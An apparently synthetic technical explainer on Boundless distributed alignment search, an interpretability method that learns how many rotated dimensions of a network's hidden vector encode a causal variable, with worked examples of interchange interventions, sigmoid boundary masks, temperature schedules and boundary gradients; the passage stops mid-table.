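# Boundless distributed alignment search: learning how many dimensions encode a variable

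## Why does distributed alignment search need a subspace size?

Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a method for testing whether a neural network carries out a proposed algorithm. It searches inside the network for the place that represents one of the algorithm's variables. To test a place, DAS copies its contents from one run of the network into another and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. DAS is part of mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

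*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS, which looks for a variable in a linear subspace of the network's internal state. The researcher has to choose the subspace's number of dimensions beforehand. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) proposed a variant, Boundless DAS, that learns this number during training.

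### Testing an algorithm by swapping values

A neural network processes its input in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden vector. The length of this vector is the representation width, $d$. A language model has one hidden vector per layer for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its input. In Alpaca 7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, each hidden vector has 4,096 coordinates. Researchers often call a single coordinate a neuron.

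The proposed algorithm is called a high-level causal model, a small program whose steps are all known and whose intermediate quantities, the high-level variables, have names. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses two-digit addition as an example. The hypothesis is that a language model adds the way children learn to, by carrying the one, and the high-level variable is the carry.

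In this example, the base input is 17 + 25 and the source input is 30 + 47. The researcher edits the run on the base, using a value from the source. In the base, the units add up to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. In the source, the units add up to 7, so the carry is 0. If the researcher runs the program on the base but sets the carry to 0, its value on the source, the program outputs 32, which isn't the correct answer to either sum.

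Making the same edit inside the network is called an interchange intervention. We first run the network on the source and record the part of the hidden vector that supposedly holds the carry. Then we run it on the base, overwrite that part with the recorded values, and run the remaining layers. An output of "32" is evidence for the hypothesis. An output of "42" would suggest that the overwritten part doesn't affect the answer, and "77" would suggest that it contains far more than the carry. Mueller and colleagues point to an argument for taking the new values from a real input instead of using zeros or noise, which is that the edited part then holds only values that the network itself produces.

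A single pair is weak evidence, so researchers repeat the edit on many pairs. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of these edits after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. If IIA is 100% over all pairs, the algorithm is a faithful summary of the network for the variables under test, in a sense that the theory of causal abstraction makes precise. Lower values measure how close the algorithm comes to being one. Even an edit that changes nothing usually scores well above zero, because on some pairs the base and the source have the same value for the variable, and the algorithm then predicts the base's ordinary output.

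### Why the swap needs a rotation

The carry example left open which part of the hidden vector to overwrite. Before DAS, researchers tried groups of neurons. Geiger and colleagues show what can go wrong with this on a network small enough to check by hand. It computes the logical AND of two bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, by way of two neurons,

$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2\sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1\sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ,$$

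and outputs "true" when $h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$ is above zero. This gives the right answer on all four inputs.

The first bit is spread over both neurons, so copying $h_1$ alone does not fully transfer it. When the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), taking the first bit from the source makes both bits 1, so the output should be "true". But copying $h_1$ from the source run into the base run gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, and the network outputs "false". Rotating the coordinate system back by 20 degrees makes the new coordinates exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$. If we replace the first coordinate with its source value and undo the rotation, the network outputs "true". With this change of coordinates, the IIA over all pairs is 100%.

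We have no reason to expect a trained network to keep its variables on the neuron axes. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that rotating a set of perpendicular directions is enough to make neurons polysemantic, meaning that each one responds to several unrelated properties, even though the directions stay perpendicular. Variables can therefore be cleanly separate even when individual neurons respond to a mix of them.

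Neurons that appear to encode a variable can also be misleading. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained small networks to see some items and then produce the same number of responses. In one network with 20 coordinates, the activity of two neurons visibly followed the running count. Copying both neurons' activity from source to base changed the count correctly in only 39.9% of cases, and the errors had no consistent pattern, such as always being off by one.

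### The DAS procedure

DAS learns the change of coordinates from data. The researcher picks a layer, and in a language model also a token position, and DAS trains a rotation $R$ for the hidden vectors found there. $R$ is a $d \times d$ orthogonal matrix: it re-expresses a vector in new perpendicular axes without stretching it, and its transpose undoes it. Write $h_b$ for the hidden vector on the base and $h_s$ for the one on the source. The edit, called a distributed interchange intervention, replaces $h_b$ with

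$$h^{*} = R^{-1}\big((I - D_k)\,R\,h_b + D_k\,R\,h_s\big).$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and $D_k$ is a diagonal matrix whose first $k$ diagonal entries are one and the rest zero, where $k$ is the subspace size. The formula rotates both vectors, takes the first $k$ rotated coordinates from the source and the other $d - k$ from the base, and rotates the result back, so that later layers receive a vector in the form they normally get. Grant and colleagues write the swap in this matrix form. Geiger and colleagues give a more general definition, in which each of several sources can fill its own block of coordinates.

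Because $R^{-1} = R^{\top}$, the formula rearranges to

$$h^{*} = h_b + R^{\top} D_k R\,(h_s - h_b).$$

The matrix $R^{\top} D_k R$ projects onto a $k$-dimensional subspace. The edit therefore projects the difference between source and base onto that subspace and adds the result to the base. The part of the base perpendicular to the subspace doesn't change. Always swapping the *first* $k$ coordinates doesn't restrict the choice of subspace, since a rotation can move any $k$ perpendicular directions into those positions.

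Each training step draws a new base and source and uses the algorithm to work out what the output should be once the variable takes its source value. It then performs the edit on the network with the current $R$, measures the gap between the network's output and this prediction by cross-entropy, and adjusts $R$ slightly by gradient descent to reduce the gap. Training uses cross-entropy because IIA only counts hits and misses, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The network's weights and the algorithm stay frozen, so training changes only the axes along which the swap splits the hidden vector.

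DAS can perform much better than a search over groups of neurons. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, with the objects in each pair either both the same or both different. They then tested whether the network follows an algorithm that first computes whether the objects within each pair are equal. DAS reached 100% IIA for the two equality variables, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached at most 60%. Mueller and colleagues compared several methods of locating variables in language models and judged DAS the best overall.

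This procedure does not learn the subspace size $k$. The size enters the formula only through $D_k$, as a whole number, so gradient descent, which works by small changes, cannot move it from $k = 1$ to $k = 2$. Geiger and colleagues therefore left $k$ as a hyperparameter, a setting that the researcher fixes before training begins. The researcher has to choose a value strictly between 0 and $d$, because the choice of $R$ makes no difference at either end. With $k = 0$ the edit leaves the base unchanged, and with $k = d$ the formula reduces to $R^{-1}R\,h_s = h_s$, which copies the whole source vector.

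### A four-coordinate example

Suppose a network's hidden vector is $(v, u_1, u_2, c)$, where $v$ and $c$ are independent fair bits and the later layers don't use $u_1$ and $u_2$. The output is $v$ XOR $c$, which is 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they are equal. The algorithm under test computes the same function, and the aim is to swap only $v$. Each quantity has its own neuron to keep the arithmetic simple, so $R$ can be the identity. If the network had mixed the four quantities with a rotation, DAS would first have to learn the inverse rotation, but the rest of the example would be the same.

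Let the base be (1, 5, 2, 0) and the source (0, 7, 9, 1). The network outputs 1 on both. With $v$ from the source and $c$ from the base, the algorithm predicts 0 XOR 0 = 0.

| Subspace size $k$ | Vector after the swap | Network's output | Predicted output | Best possible IIA over all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 5, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | (0, 7, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | (0, 7, 9, 0) | 0 | 0 | 100% |
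| 4 | (0, 7, 9, 1) | 1 | 0 | 50% |

At $k = 2$ the swap also copies $u_1$, and at $k = 3$ it copies $u_2$ too. Neither affects the output, because nothing downstream depends on them. At $k = 4$ the swap copies $c$ as well. The network then computes its output from the source's $v$ and $c$, whereas the prediction combines the source's $v$ with the base's $c$. The two agree exactly when the base and source have the same $c$, which is half the time. Copying nothing also scores 50%, because the base's output matches the prediction whenever the two inputs have the same $v$.

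Only a good rotation reaches the 100% scores. At $k = 3$, a rotation that puts $v$, $u_1$ and $c$ in the swapped block and leaves out $u_2$ does no better than $k = 4$. To reach 100%, the rotation must leave out the dimension that holds $c$.

### Too small, too large, and too many to try

In the example a single dimension holds $v$, but real variables may need more. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that some language models represent the days of the week as points around one circle and the months as points around another, and that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles when they add days or months. A circle spans two dimensions. If a researcher copies only one of the two coordinates from "Friday" into a run on "Monday", the other keeps its Monday value, and the resulting point will generally lie off the circle and represent no day. With $k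 = 1$, the researcher could therefore get a low IIA and wrongly conclude that the variable is missing from that layer. The loss from using too few dimensions can also be mild. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026), an experiment on Qwen2.5-3B gave a score of 0.883 with one dimension, 0.967 with two and 1.000 with four.

Choosing a large $k$ for safety can cause the opposite problem, because each dimension added to the swapped block leaves one fewer for preserving the base's other content. In the four-coordinate example, $k = 3$ worked because the output depended on only one other thing, $c$, which fit in the one remaining dimension. If the output had also depended on $u_2$, $k = 3$ would have failed too. A language model's hidden vector holds much besides the variable under test, and nobody knows in advance how much of that other content affects the output.

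The straightforward way to choose a size is to train a separate rotation for every size and compare the results. For a hidden vector of 1,024 coordinates, this would mean running DAS for every $k$ from 1 to 1,024, which Wu and colleagues call infeasible in practice. Those runs would cover only one layer and one token position, and a search for a variable usually includes many of both. Researchers therefore pick a few sizes by rule of thumb, and Wu and colleagues warn that this risks missing genuine structure.

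Rules of thumb for choosing the size vary. Grant and colleagues by default try 16 dimensions and half the representation width, and keep whichever scores better. *Beyond the Readout* (2026), a paper on how models represent numbers in text and images, tries 16, 22 and 32. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) follows earlier papers in using a single dimension throughout. Any of these sizes may suit the variable being studied, but in each case the true size could be one that wasn't tried.

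Boundless DAS replaces standard DAS's manual search over $k$ by learning $k$ during training. Wu and colleagues replace the hard cutoff after the $k$-th rotated coordinate with a soft one, and gradient descent adjusts its position together with the rotation. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026), which studies how language models choose between "he", "she" and "they", describes the difference between the two methods in the same way.

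## How does a boundary mask make the size learnable?

In standard DAS the swapped block has a hard edge. Wu and colleagues blur this edge, so that a coordinate near it takes part of its value from the source and part from the base. The position of the edge becomes a real number, the boundary $b$, which gradient descent can adjust along with the rotation.

### Why a hard edge has no gradient

Since $k$ is a whole number, gradient descent cannot adjust it in small steps. Letting the edge sit at any real position $b$, and swapping every rotated coordinate whose index is below $b$, doesn't solve this. If $b$ moves from 2,048.2 to 2,048.4, the same coordinates are swapped, so the loss doesn't change. When $b$ passes 2,049, one more coordinate switches from base to source all at once, and the loss jumps. The slope of the loss with respect to $b$ is therefore zero between jumps and undefined at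 them, so it gives gradient descent no direction in which to move $b$.

A soft edge turns the staircase into a slope. Let rotated coordinate $i$ take the share

$$m_i = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{b - i}{\beta}\right), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}},$$

of its value from the source, and the rest from the base. The sigmoid rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at $x = 0$. The share is therefore close to 1 well before the boundary, one half at the boundary, and close to 0 well beyond it. The temperature $\beta$ sets how many coordinates the transition covers.

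With $\beta = 50$, moving $b$ from 2,048 to 2,049 raises the share of coordinate 2,048 from 0.500 to 0.505. The shares of the coordinates on either side rise by similar or smaller amounts. In a wide vector the increases add up to almost exactly one, so the swap includes one more dimension's worth of source content, spread over a few hundred coordinates. Each share changes smoothly with $b$, so the edited vector and the loss do too.

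The derivative of the share with respect to the boundary $b$ is $m_i(1 - m_i)/\beta$. It peaks at the boundary, where it equals $1/(4\beta)$, or 0.005 at $\beta = 50$. A thousand dimensions away, it is about $4 \times 10^{-11}$. The gradient on $b$ therefore depends almost entirely on what the rotation has placed near the boundary. Lowering the temperature concentrates the gradient even closer to the boundary. At $\beta = 0.1$, the derivative is 2.5 at the boundary and about $2 \times 10^{-8}$ two dimensions away.

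### The mask as a product of two sigmoids

The share $m_i$ has only an upper edge. If several variables are to sit side by side in the rotated vector, each block needs a lower edge as well. Wu and colleagues therefore multiply two sigmoids. For the variable whose block runs from boundary $b_j$ to boundary $b_{j+1}$, the weight on rotated coordinate $i$ is

$$M_{j,i} = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{i - b_j}{\beta}\right) \times \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{b_{j+1} - i}{\beta}\right).$$

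The first factor is small below $b_j$ and the second is small above $b_{j+1}$, so the product is large only between the two boundaries. The boundary mask is the full list of weights. Wu and colleagues use $k$ for the coordinate index here, although they use it elsewhere for the number of sources. Trinley and colleagues use $i$ when they restate the formula, which leaves $k$ free for the subspace size.

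With one variable, the lower boundary stays at 0 and training adjusts only the upper one. This adds almost no trainable parameters. In *Boundless DAS*, a code tutorial for the method, Wu (2023) counts 16,777,218, two more than the $4{,}096^2$ entries of the rotation matrix. A preset schedule lowers the temperature from 50 to 0.1.

The following weights are for a hidden vector as wide as Alpaca's, with $d = 4{,}096$ and the upper boundary at 2,048.

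| Rotated coordinate $i$ | Weight at $\beta = 50$ | Weight at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 110 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,948 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 2,048 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2,148 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 3,000 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A sigmoid equals 0.9 at $x = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$ and 0.1 at $x \approx -2.2$, so the weight falls from 0.9 to 0.1 over about $4.4\beta$ dimensions. At $\beta = 50$ this is 220 dimensions, roughly 5% of the vector. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is 0.44 of a dimension, so at most one or two coordinates still have a weight visibly different from 0 or 1.

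Temperature is measured in dimensions, so the same value has a different effect in a small model. Take $d = 64$, $b = 32$ and $\beta = 50$. The transition zone is still 220 dimensions, more than three times the length of the vector. The weights are 0.33 at $i = 0$, 0.34 at $i = 16$, 0.33 at the boundary and 0.27 at the last coordinate. The mask therefore has no recognisable edge, and every coordinate is a blend of about one third source and two thirds base. An edge covering 5% of the vector, as in the 4,096-dimensional case, would require $\beta \approx 0.8$. A researcher who reuses a temperature schedule on a model of another width should therefore rescale it.

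Coordinate 0, in the first row of the table, stays half-swapped throughout training. The pseudocode in Wu and colleagues' paper numbers the rotated coordinates from 0, which is also where the lower boundary sits, so for $i = 0$ the first factor is $\text{sigmoid}(0) = 0.5$ at any temperature. Lowering $\beta$ brings the weights of coordinates 1, 2, 3 and so on close to 1, but it doesn't change this factor for coordinate 0.

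### The weighted swap

The edit itself hardly changes from standard DAS. Write $M$ for the mask of a single variable and $\circ$ for multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The weighted interchange intervention replaces the base vector $h_b$ with

$$h^{*} = R^{-1}\big((1 - M) \circ R\,h_b + M \circ R\,h_s\big).$$

Each rotated coordinate is now a weighted average of its base and source values. If the first $k$ weights are one and the rest are zero, this is the DAS formula. The paper's simplified pseudocode omits the rotation of the source vector, so the equation is the better guide for implementation.

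The four-coordinate network from the previous section shows what a weighted average does to a variable. Its hidden vector is $(v, u_1, u_2, c)$, its output is $v$ XOR $c$, and the aim is to copy $v$ but not $c$. The base is (1, 5, 2, 0), the source is (0, 7, 9, 1), the boundary is at 2.5, and the rotation is the identity.

At $\beta = 1$ the four weights are 0.46, 0.60, 0.55 and 0.36, and the edited vector is (0.54, 6.20, 5.84, 0.36). Here $v$ and $c$ are no longer bits, so the XOR rule does not define an output for them, and the network never produces such values on a real input. A trained network would still return an output, and the training loss would depend on how it treats these in-between values.

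At $\beta = 0.1$ the edited vector is (0.50, 7.00, 8.95, 0.01). The upper edge is now sharp enough to keep $c$ at its base value, but $v$ is halfway between 0 and 1 because it occupies coordinate 0. The rotation can fix this by exchanging the first two axes, which puts the unimportant $u_1$ at coordinate 0 and $v$ at coordinate 1. In the order $(u_1, v, u_2, c)$ the result is (6.00, 0.00, 8.95, 0.01), and $v$ has its source value. In a vector with thousands of dimensions, the rotation can usually find some unimportant direction to put at the half-swapped coordinate, though this may be harder in a very small network.

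### Several variables in one vector

A high-level algorithm may have more than one variable. One of the algorithms that Wu and colleagues test on Alpaca checks separately whether an amount is above a lower bound and whether it is below an upper one. Boundless DAS gives each variable its own block, using an ordered list of boundaries that starts at $b_0 = 0$. The first variable has the coordinates from $b_0$ to $b_1$, the second has those from $b_1$ to $b_2$, and everything beyond the last boundary is a leftover block that always comes from the base. (The paper numbers its masks from one. Taken literally, this would start the first variable's block at $b_1$ and leave the coordinates before it unused.)

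Each variable can have its own source. Write $M_j$ for the mask of variable $j$ and $h_{s_j}$ for the hidden vector on its source. The general swap is

$$h^{*} = R^{-1}\Big(\big(1 - \textstyle\sum_j M_j\big) \circ R\,h_b + \sum_j M_j \circ R\,h_{s_j}\Big).$$

Suppose $b_1 = 400$, $b_2 = 800$ and $\beta = 50$ in a 4,096-dimensional vector. Coordinate 200 comes almost entirely from the first variable's source. Coordinate 380, just before the shared boundary, takes 60% of its value from the first source and 40% from the second. Coordinate 800 takes half its value from the second source and half from the base. Raising $b_1$ transfers dimensions from the second variable to the first, while moving $b_2$ changes how much of the vector comes from the base.

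In the Alpaca experiments, Wu and colleagues used a restricted version with a single source per edit and, for simplicity, blocks of equal width. This version therefore could not learn different sizes for two variables, even if the network used three dimensions for one and three hundred for the other.

The general formula can also give the base a negative weight when the temperature is high compared with the block widths. Every sigmoid is then close to one half, so every mask is close to one quarter wherever its block lies. With five variables, the masks would sum to about 1.25, and the base's weight in the average would be about −0.25. The problem disappears as the temperature falls, and it cannot arise with the one or two variables that Wu and colleagues aligned.

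### Why a single block is enough

The mask can only select neighbouring coordinates. As with the first $k$ coordinates in standard DAS, this doesn't restrict the choice of subspace, because the rotation can reorder the axes. Suppose that the best edit for some rotation $R$ swaps coordinates 7, 300 and 2,911. Let $\Pi$ be the permutation matrix that moves these three to the front of the list. A permutation matrix is orthogonal, so $\Pi R$ is also an allowed change of coordinates, and

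$$(\Pi R)^{\top} D_3\,(\Pi R) = R^{\top}\,(\Pi^{\top} D_3\,\Pi)\,R = R^{\top} D_{\{7,\,300,\,2911\}}\,R.$$

Here $D_3$ has ones in its first three diagonal places, and the matrix on the right has ones at positions 7, 300 and 2,911. Both sides describe the same projection and therefore the same edit. Some permutations are reflections rather than strict rotations, but reversing the sign of one axis corrects this without changing the subspace. The argument also works for several variables if their subspaces are perpendicular to one another, because we can list the axes one variable at a time and put the remaining axes at the end.

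One trainable number per boundary can therefore replace 4,096 separate on/off switches. This requires a rotation, because the order of neurons in a hidden vector is arbitrary and a block of neighbours has no special meaning. Stanford NLP's *pyvene.models.interventions*, the class list of a library for interventions on neural networks, includes both the boundary mask in rotated space and a sigmoid mask over unrotated neurons.

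The permutation argument concerns which edits the method can express once the mask is binary. During training, the order of the axes matters more than it does in standard DAS. Rotating the axes within a hard-edged block doesn't change the edit, but with a soft edge the weights vary by position, so directions at coordinates 1,000 and 2,040 do not count equally. The loss is lowest when the directions that carry the variable lie well inside the block and the content that must survive lies well outside it. Gradient descent may not find such an arrangement even though one exists. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that training can get trapped in a local optimum, so they ran every experiment with three random seeds and reported the best result.

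### From a soft mask to a subspace

DAS tests whether a variable occupies a particular subspace, meaning certain directions and no others. A soft mask does not yet pick out a subspace. Swapping with a mask multiplies the difference between source and base by the matrix $R^{\top}\,\text{diag}(M)\,R$. This matrix is a projection onto a subspace only if applying it twice gives the same result as applying it once, so every weight must equal its own square, which is true only of 0 and 1. A weight of 0.88, for example, becomes 0.77 on the second application. At $\beta = 50$, every coordinate, including those far beyond the boundary, also receives at least a trace of the source.

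Partial copying can inflate a score. Suppose that a rotated coordinate holds 0 on the base and 1 on the source, and that a later layer responds only to whether it exceeds 0.1. If this coordinate lies 100 dimensions beyond the boundary, its weight at $\beta = 50$ is 0.12. The edit raises it to 0.12, and the later layer responds as if we had copied it completely. The block's IIA under the soft mask would then include the effect of a dimension that lies outside the block. Partial copying can also deflate a score. If the later layer requires a value above 0.9, a coordinate 100 dimensions inside the boundary, with its weight of 0.88, will appear to have no effect.

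For evaluation, Wu and colleagues therefore snap the mask by setting every weight to 0 or 1. The snapped masks divide the rotated space into perpendicular subspaces, one for each variable and one for the leftover, and IIA then measures a true interchange intervention. The obvious way to snap is to round each weight to the nearer whole number. But coordinate 0 always has a weight of one half, so the software's rounding rule determines whether it belongs to the block, which can change the learned width by one dimension.

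Rounding the weights only makes sense when the temperature is low relative to the block's width. In the 64-dimensional example no weight exceeded 0.34, so rounding would set them all to zero and leave an empty subspace, even though the boundary was at 32. A block of width $w$ has its largest weight at its midpoint, where both factors equal $\text{sigmoid}(w/2\beta)$. Their product exceeds one half only if $w$ is greater than about $1.76\beta$. At $\beta = 50$, rounding would set every weight to zero in any block narrower than 88 dimensions. At $\beta = 0.1$ the limit is 0.18 of a dimension, which is too small to matter.

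When training ends at a low temperature, snapping should change little. The test loop in Wu's tutorial uses the same soft intervention as training, with no rounding. The tutorial updates the temperature only every fourth step, so $\beta$ stops at about 0.2 and the transition zone is 0.9 of a dimension wide. The test score is therefore for a slightly soft mask, but apart from coordinate 0, only the one or two coordinates nearest the boundary could make it differ from the score after snapping. If training stops early, or the best checkpoint comes from the middle of a run, snapping may change more, so IIA should be measured after it.

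### The origin in fluid simulation

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, who developed Boundless DAS, credit the idea to *Learning to Accelerate Partial Differential Equations via Latent Global Evolution* (2022), by Tailin Wu, Maruyama and Leskovec. Partial differential equations describe how quantities such as the velocity of a fluid change over space and time. The paper trains a neural network to imitate a slow numerical solver for these equations, then uses the network to design the walls of a container.

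The container is a box on a grid of 128 × 128 cells, with one inlet and two outlets. Smoke drifts through it, and the task is to position the openings so that 30% of the smoke leaves by the lower outlet and 70% by the upper one. In one run, 55% of the smoke left by the lower outlet at the starting positions and 32% after optimisation. The network receives the walls as a binary mask that marks each grid cell as inside or outside the simulated region. Moving an opening by a fraction of a cell doesn't change the mask, so the mask blocks the gradient for the same reason that the hard edge in DAS does.

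Tailin Wu and colleagues replaced the binary mask with a soft one. For a wall segment with ends at $x_1$ and $x_2$, the weight of cell $i$ is a sigmoid of its signed distance divided by a temperature. Outside the segment, this is the distance to the nearer end, with a negative sign. Inside, it is the harmonic mean of the distances to both ends, which gives more weight to the smaller distance. They lower the temperature as the optimisation proceeds. The edge is wide at first, so each wall influences more cells and gives a stronger gradient, and it narrows as the temperature falls, which locates the opening more accurately.

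Boundless DAS adopts the trainable edge, the sigmoid with a temperature and the gradual sharpening, but it replaces the harmonic-mean formula with a product of two sigmoids. The difference shows when the temperature is high. The harmonic mean gives every cell strictly inside the segment a weight above one half, so a mask built with it would keep its full width when rounded, at any temperature. For a segment from 0 to 32 at $\beta = 50$, the middle cell gets 0.58 under the harmonic mean and 0.34 under the product.

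The two problems also differ in what an index means. Cells 80 and 81 in the container are physically adjacent, and the optimisation cannot rearrange them, so it only has to learn where the edge goes. Boundless DAS has to learn the edge and the order of the coordinates together, because the rotation determines which coordinates are numbered 80 and 81, and the rotation keeps changing while the boundary moves.

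Tailin Wu and colleagues also tested whether lowering the temperature helps. They compared lowering it from 0.1 to 0.05 with holding it at 0.05, over 50 starting configurations, and checked the resulting designs with the numerical solver. The share of smoke leaving by the lower outlet missed its target by 0.035 with the falling temperature and by 0.041 with the constant one. The improvement is small, and even a temperature of 0.1 gives an edge less than half a cell wide, so the comparison is weak evidence for starting with an edge hundreds of dimensions wide, as Boundless DAS does.

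## What moves the boundary during training, and where does it stop?

While Boundless DAS trains, the cross-entropy loss pushes the boundary outward when copying more of the source brings the network's answer closer to the algorithm's, and inward when copying more moves it further away. A width penalty, which appears in Wu's tutorial code but not in the paper's objective, pushes the boundary inward throughout. If training runs long enough, the boundary settles where these two effects balance.

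### One training run

Wu and colleagues trained on a task in which Alpaca 7B answers "yes" if an amount lies within a price range and "no" otherwise. In one of their examples, the base input has the range 2.50 to 7.50 and the amount 1.50, and the source input has the range 3.50 to 8.50 and the amount 9.50. Both answers should be "no", because the base amount is too low and the source amount is too high. The high-level variable is "the amount is above the lower bound", which is false on the base and true on the source. If we set it to true on the base, the algorithm answers "yes", since 1.50 is also below 7.50. Neither input gives this answer by itself, so the edit has to copy the variable without the rest of the source.

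Each training step follows standard DAS, except that it mixes the two rotated vectors using the boundary mask instead of swapping a fixed block of dimensions. After each batch of pairs, gradient descent updates both the rotation and the boundary, and the temperature $\beta$ decreases slightly.

An ordinary gradient step would stretch the rotation's axes or tilt them towards one another, so the code trains an unconstrained matrix and converts it to an orthogonal one with a matrix exponential. This conversion keeps several copies of the matrix in memory, which limits the size of the rotation the method can train. Aligning ten tokens of Alpaca jointly would take a rotation with 1.6 billion entries, too many for the A100 GPU that Wu and colleagues used.

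The paper and Wu's tutorial use similar settings, but not identical ones.

| Setting | Wu and colleagues | Wu's tutorial |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 20,000 | 8,000 |
| Passes through the data (epochs) | 3 | 3 |
| Batch size | 64 | 64, in four groups of 16 |
| Updates in the whole run | about 940 | 374 |
| Optimiser | Adam | Adam |
| Learning rate, rotation | 0.001 | 0.001 at its peak |
| Learning rate, boundary | 0.01 | 0.01 at its peak |
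| Temperature | 50 to 0.1 | 50 to 0.1, in equal steps |
| Width penalty | none in the objective | 1.0 × boundary |
| Version kept | best on an evaluation set | last |

The boundary has a learning rate ten times that of the rotation because Wu and colleagues wanted it to converge faster. The tutorial also raises both rates gradually from zero. Its schedule is set for 1,500 updates, but the code performs an update only after every fourth group of examples, so the run has just 374. The warm-up takes 150 of these, or 40% of the run instead of the intended 10%, and the rates have fallen only to 83% of their peak when training ends.

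### The gradient on the boundary

The previous section gave the derivative of one coordinate's weight with respect to $b$. To see which way the boundary moves, we also need the effect of that weight on the loss. After the swap, rotated coordinate $i$ has the value $r_{b,i} + m_i\,(r_{s,i} - r_{b,i})$, where $r_b = R\,h_b$ and $r_s = R\,h_s$ are the rotated base and source vectors. Let $g_i$ be the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to this value. By the chain rule,

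$$\frac{\partial\,\text{CE}}{\partial b} = \sum_i w_i\,a_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{m_i(1 - m_i)}{\beta}, \qquad a_i = g_i\,(r_{s,i} - r_{b,i}).$$

(This leaves out the mask's lower edge, which matters only for coordinates near 0.)

$a_i$ estimates how much the cross-entropy would change if coordinate $i$ came entirely from the source instead of the base. It is negative for a coordinate that carries the variable, positive for one whose base value must be kept, and zero for one that later layers ignore. When the edge spans several coordinates, the weights $w_i$ sum to about one, so the gradient is a weighted average of $a_i$ over the coordinates near the boundary. If copying these coordinates from the source lowers the loss on average, gradient descent moves the boundary outward to include more of them.

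The temperature determines how many dimensions enter this average. With equal steps from 50 to 0.1, the average narrows as follows.

| Share of the run completed | $\beta$ | Dimensions that hold 80% of the weight | Largest possible weight on one dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 220 | 0.005 |
| 50% | 25 | 110 | 0.010 |
| 90% | 5.1 | 22 | 0.049 |
| 98% | 1.1 | 4.8 | 0.23 |
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.44 | 2.5 |

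Suppose the boundary is at 2,048 and the only useful direction nearby is at coordinate 2,198, with $a_i = -1$. At $\beta = 50$ the gradient on $b$ is −0.0009, which pulls the boundary slowly but steadily towards that direction. At $\beta = 5$ the gradient is about $-2 \times 10^{-14}$, which is effectively zero. The boundary can therefore respond to content more than a hundred dimensions away early in training, but only to the few coordinates beside it near the end.

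At the lowest temperature, $\beta = 0.1$, the hard-edge problem partly returns. A coordinate gets a weight of 2.5 when $b$ lies exactly on it, but when $b$ lies halfway between two coordinates, their weights add up to only 0.13. The gradient depends more on where $b$ falls between two whole numbers than on what the dimensions contain, so a run that started at this temperature would have little chance of finding a good width.

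Training also updates the rotation, and the soft edge affects these updates. If we turn axes $i$ and $j$ slightly towards each other, the edit changes in proportion to $m_i - m_j$, the difference between their weights. Two axes deep inside the block have nearly equal weights, so turning them towards each other barely changes the loss. But with the boundary at 2,048 and $\beta = 50$, coordinates 1,948 and 2,148 have weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the useful direction is at 2,148, gradient descent can lower the loss by turning it towards 1,948.

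This lets the block shrink without losing the variable. As the boundary moves inward, its transition zone reaches directions that were well inside the block. The weights of the useful directions begin to fall, the loss rises, and the rotation moves those directions further in. This takes many updates, so it works best while the transition zone is wide and the boundary moves slowly.

### A boundary measured as a fraction

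The paper describes the boundary as a number between 0 and $d$, but the code stores it as a fraction of the vector's length. *IOI with DAS* (Wu, 2023) applies the method to GPT-2, a small language model with 768 coordinates per hidden vector. It multiplies the stored boundary by the vector's length to get the upper edge of the mask, and by 768, rounding up, to get the number of swapped dimensions.

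The learning rate of 0.01 only makes sense if the boundary is measured as a fraction of the vector. When successive gradients have the same sign, Adam changes a parameter by roughly the learning rate at each update, whatever the size of the gradient. A boundary measured in dimensions could therefore move fewer than ten dimensions in the 940 updates of a run in the paper. A boundary measured as a fraction could cross the whole vector in about 100 updates.

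The convention also lets us put an upper limit on the learned width in Wu's tutorial on the price task, where the training log does not print it. The last line of the log shows a loss of 0.35, including the penalty, and 94% accuracy on 16 examples, which means one error. In that example the correct token had a probability of at most one half, so the example adds at least $\ln 2 / 16 \approx 0.04$ to the average cross-entropy. That leaves at most 0.31 for the boundary penalty, so the block contained at most 31% of the vector, or about 1,280 dimensions, and possibly far fewer.

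### What the width penalty adds

The objective in the paper is cross-entropy alone. In the tutorial, the code adds the boundary itself to the loss. If $w$ is the width of the block in dimensions, the total is

$$L = \text{CE} + \lambda\,\frac{w}{d},$$

with $\lambda = 1$ in the tutorial.

The four-coordinate network from the first section shows why this term matters. There the edit has to copy $v$ but not $c$, and $u_1$ and $u_2$ are idle. Suppose the network gives 95% probability to the answer it computes. The cross-entropy is $-\ln 0.95 = 0.05$ if the algorithm predicts that answer, and $-\ln 0.05 = 3.00$ if it predicts the other one. The values below are averages over all pairs, with a hard-edged mask.

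| Subspace size $k$ | Cross-entropy | Penalty at $\lambda = 1$ | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
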